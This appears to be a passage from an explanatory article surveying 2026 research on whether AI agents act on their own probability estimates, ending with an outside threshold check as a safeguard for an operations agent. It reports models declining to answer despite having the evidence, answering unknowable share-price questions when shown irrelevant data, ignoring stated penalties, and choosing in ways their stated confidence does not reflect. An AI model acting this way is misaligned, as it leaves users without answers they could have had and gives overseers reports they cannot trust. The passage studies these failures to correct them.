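Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made agents less likely to answer before they had enough evidence, but more likely to give no answer once they had it. Search-R1, the most cautious of the trained agents, answered without good evidence in 22.6% of runs and failed to answer despite having it in 18.7%.

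Waiting for evidence was useful in these tasks, as the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they had none. But the benchmark counts every answer without sufficient evidence as a mistake, regardless of the stakes or the effort of searching further. It might therefore fail an operations agent that acted at a 7.4% probability, with three precedents as evidence, even though acting was the better choice. All the agents were built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

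### When useless evidence prompts action

More evidence can also lead an agent to act when it shouldn't. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave 12 models 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. Such short-term movements are nearly as unpredictable as coin flips, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline to answer on the grounds that nobody could know.

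The models chose to answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of technical indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 points to 7.7. The answers they gave with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%.

Several controls narrow down the explanation:

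- **Another company's panel.** When the panel belonged to a different company, models answered only 3.5% of the time, so the mere presence of data wasn't enough.
- **Answerable questions.** In a related test, models answered questions about what a panel showed with 99.9% accuracy and never declined one. They could read the panels and weren't refusing out of general caution.
- **Judging first.** When an instruction told models to decide whether the outcome was knowable before choosing, the share of answers fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%.

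In a separate experiment with 24 events, Aggarwal replaced the data with false values taken from the same asset on other dates. Models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data and 36.8% with a full panel of entirely false data. Models answered more often with either full panel, although neither could help with the question. The similarity between the two full-panel rates matters less, because the models had no way to tell that the figures were false.

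Most of the effect also came from three Claude models, which answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel, the real one or the one with false indicators. Four other models never answered with any of the three panels, and three others nearly always did.

The result also depends on what counts as an answer. Aggarwal counted every choice to answer, even if the model then gave a probability of 52%. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% reduces the 54.0% to 7.5%. A forecast near 50% accurately describes a coin flip, and the prompt didn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. The study shows that irrelevant data can change which action a model chooses, but not that the models became confident or that answering was always harmful.

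Aggarwal then trained a small model (3 billion parameters) on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Afterwards it answered none of the 40 share-price questions, even with the full panel, but still answered all the questions that the panel could settle. On a separate test set, it declined unknowable questions about the present, such as the result of a covered die, but didn't decline to calculate when a timer would ring, so it hadn't simply learned to decline questions about the future.

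The remedy failed under some prompts. When the required format left no room for written reasoning, the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. In one run, a variant trained on 516 cases answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency prices and the weather, and attached a probability to each answer. The experiments trained only one small model, so they don't show whether the method would work on the larger models that had the problem.

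An operations agent could face the same temptation when reading a monitoring dashboard. Current processor load and memory use may have no bearing on whether a configuration change will cause an outage. These figures should affect the agent's decision only if they change its estimate or the stakes.

### Whether models act on their own estimates

An accurate estimate is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost a stated penalty of λ points, and skipping scored 0. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

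The models barely responded to the penalty. Even when it was 100, they answered almost every question, including many on which their stated confidence was far too low to justify answering. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. It worked better to apply the threshold to their stated confidence from outside the model. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this reduced GPT-5-mini's average loss from 0.54 to 0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models still lost points on average because they were too confident in their wrong answers.

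A newer study suggests that stronger models follow thresholds more closely. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models to make decisions about kidney disease screening, a social deduction game and the results of social science experiments. They presented each threshold in three ways. For 10%, they stated the threshold directly, said that missing a case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won nine points or lost one.

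Of three models examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated thresholds, regardless of how the prompt expressed them. The weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording, and they often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet, for example. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because judging an outside event is a different task from deciding whether to trust one's own answer. But a developer shouldn't assume that "act below 10%" and "an outage costs ten times what the change is worth" will produce the same behaviour in every model.

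A model's choices can also reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and separately asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability included everything a model had inferred about the patient, the model's choice would give no further information about whether the patient had the condition.

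In all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, the model's choice helped predict the true condition even when its stated probability was already known. The improvement was mostly small. Prediction error fell by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Choices generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception.

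For the outage decision, a separate program can serve as a simple safeguard by comparing the agent's estimate with the 10% threshold. If the agent wants to act at 12.5% or hold back at 7.4%, the program can stop and ask it to explain. The program shouldn't automatically overrule a decision to hold back, because the agent may have noticed something that its estimate doesn't include. In that case, the agent should revise the estimate or tell its overseer what it noticed.
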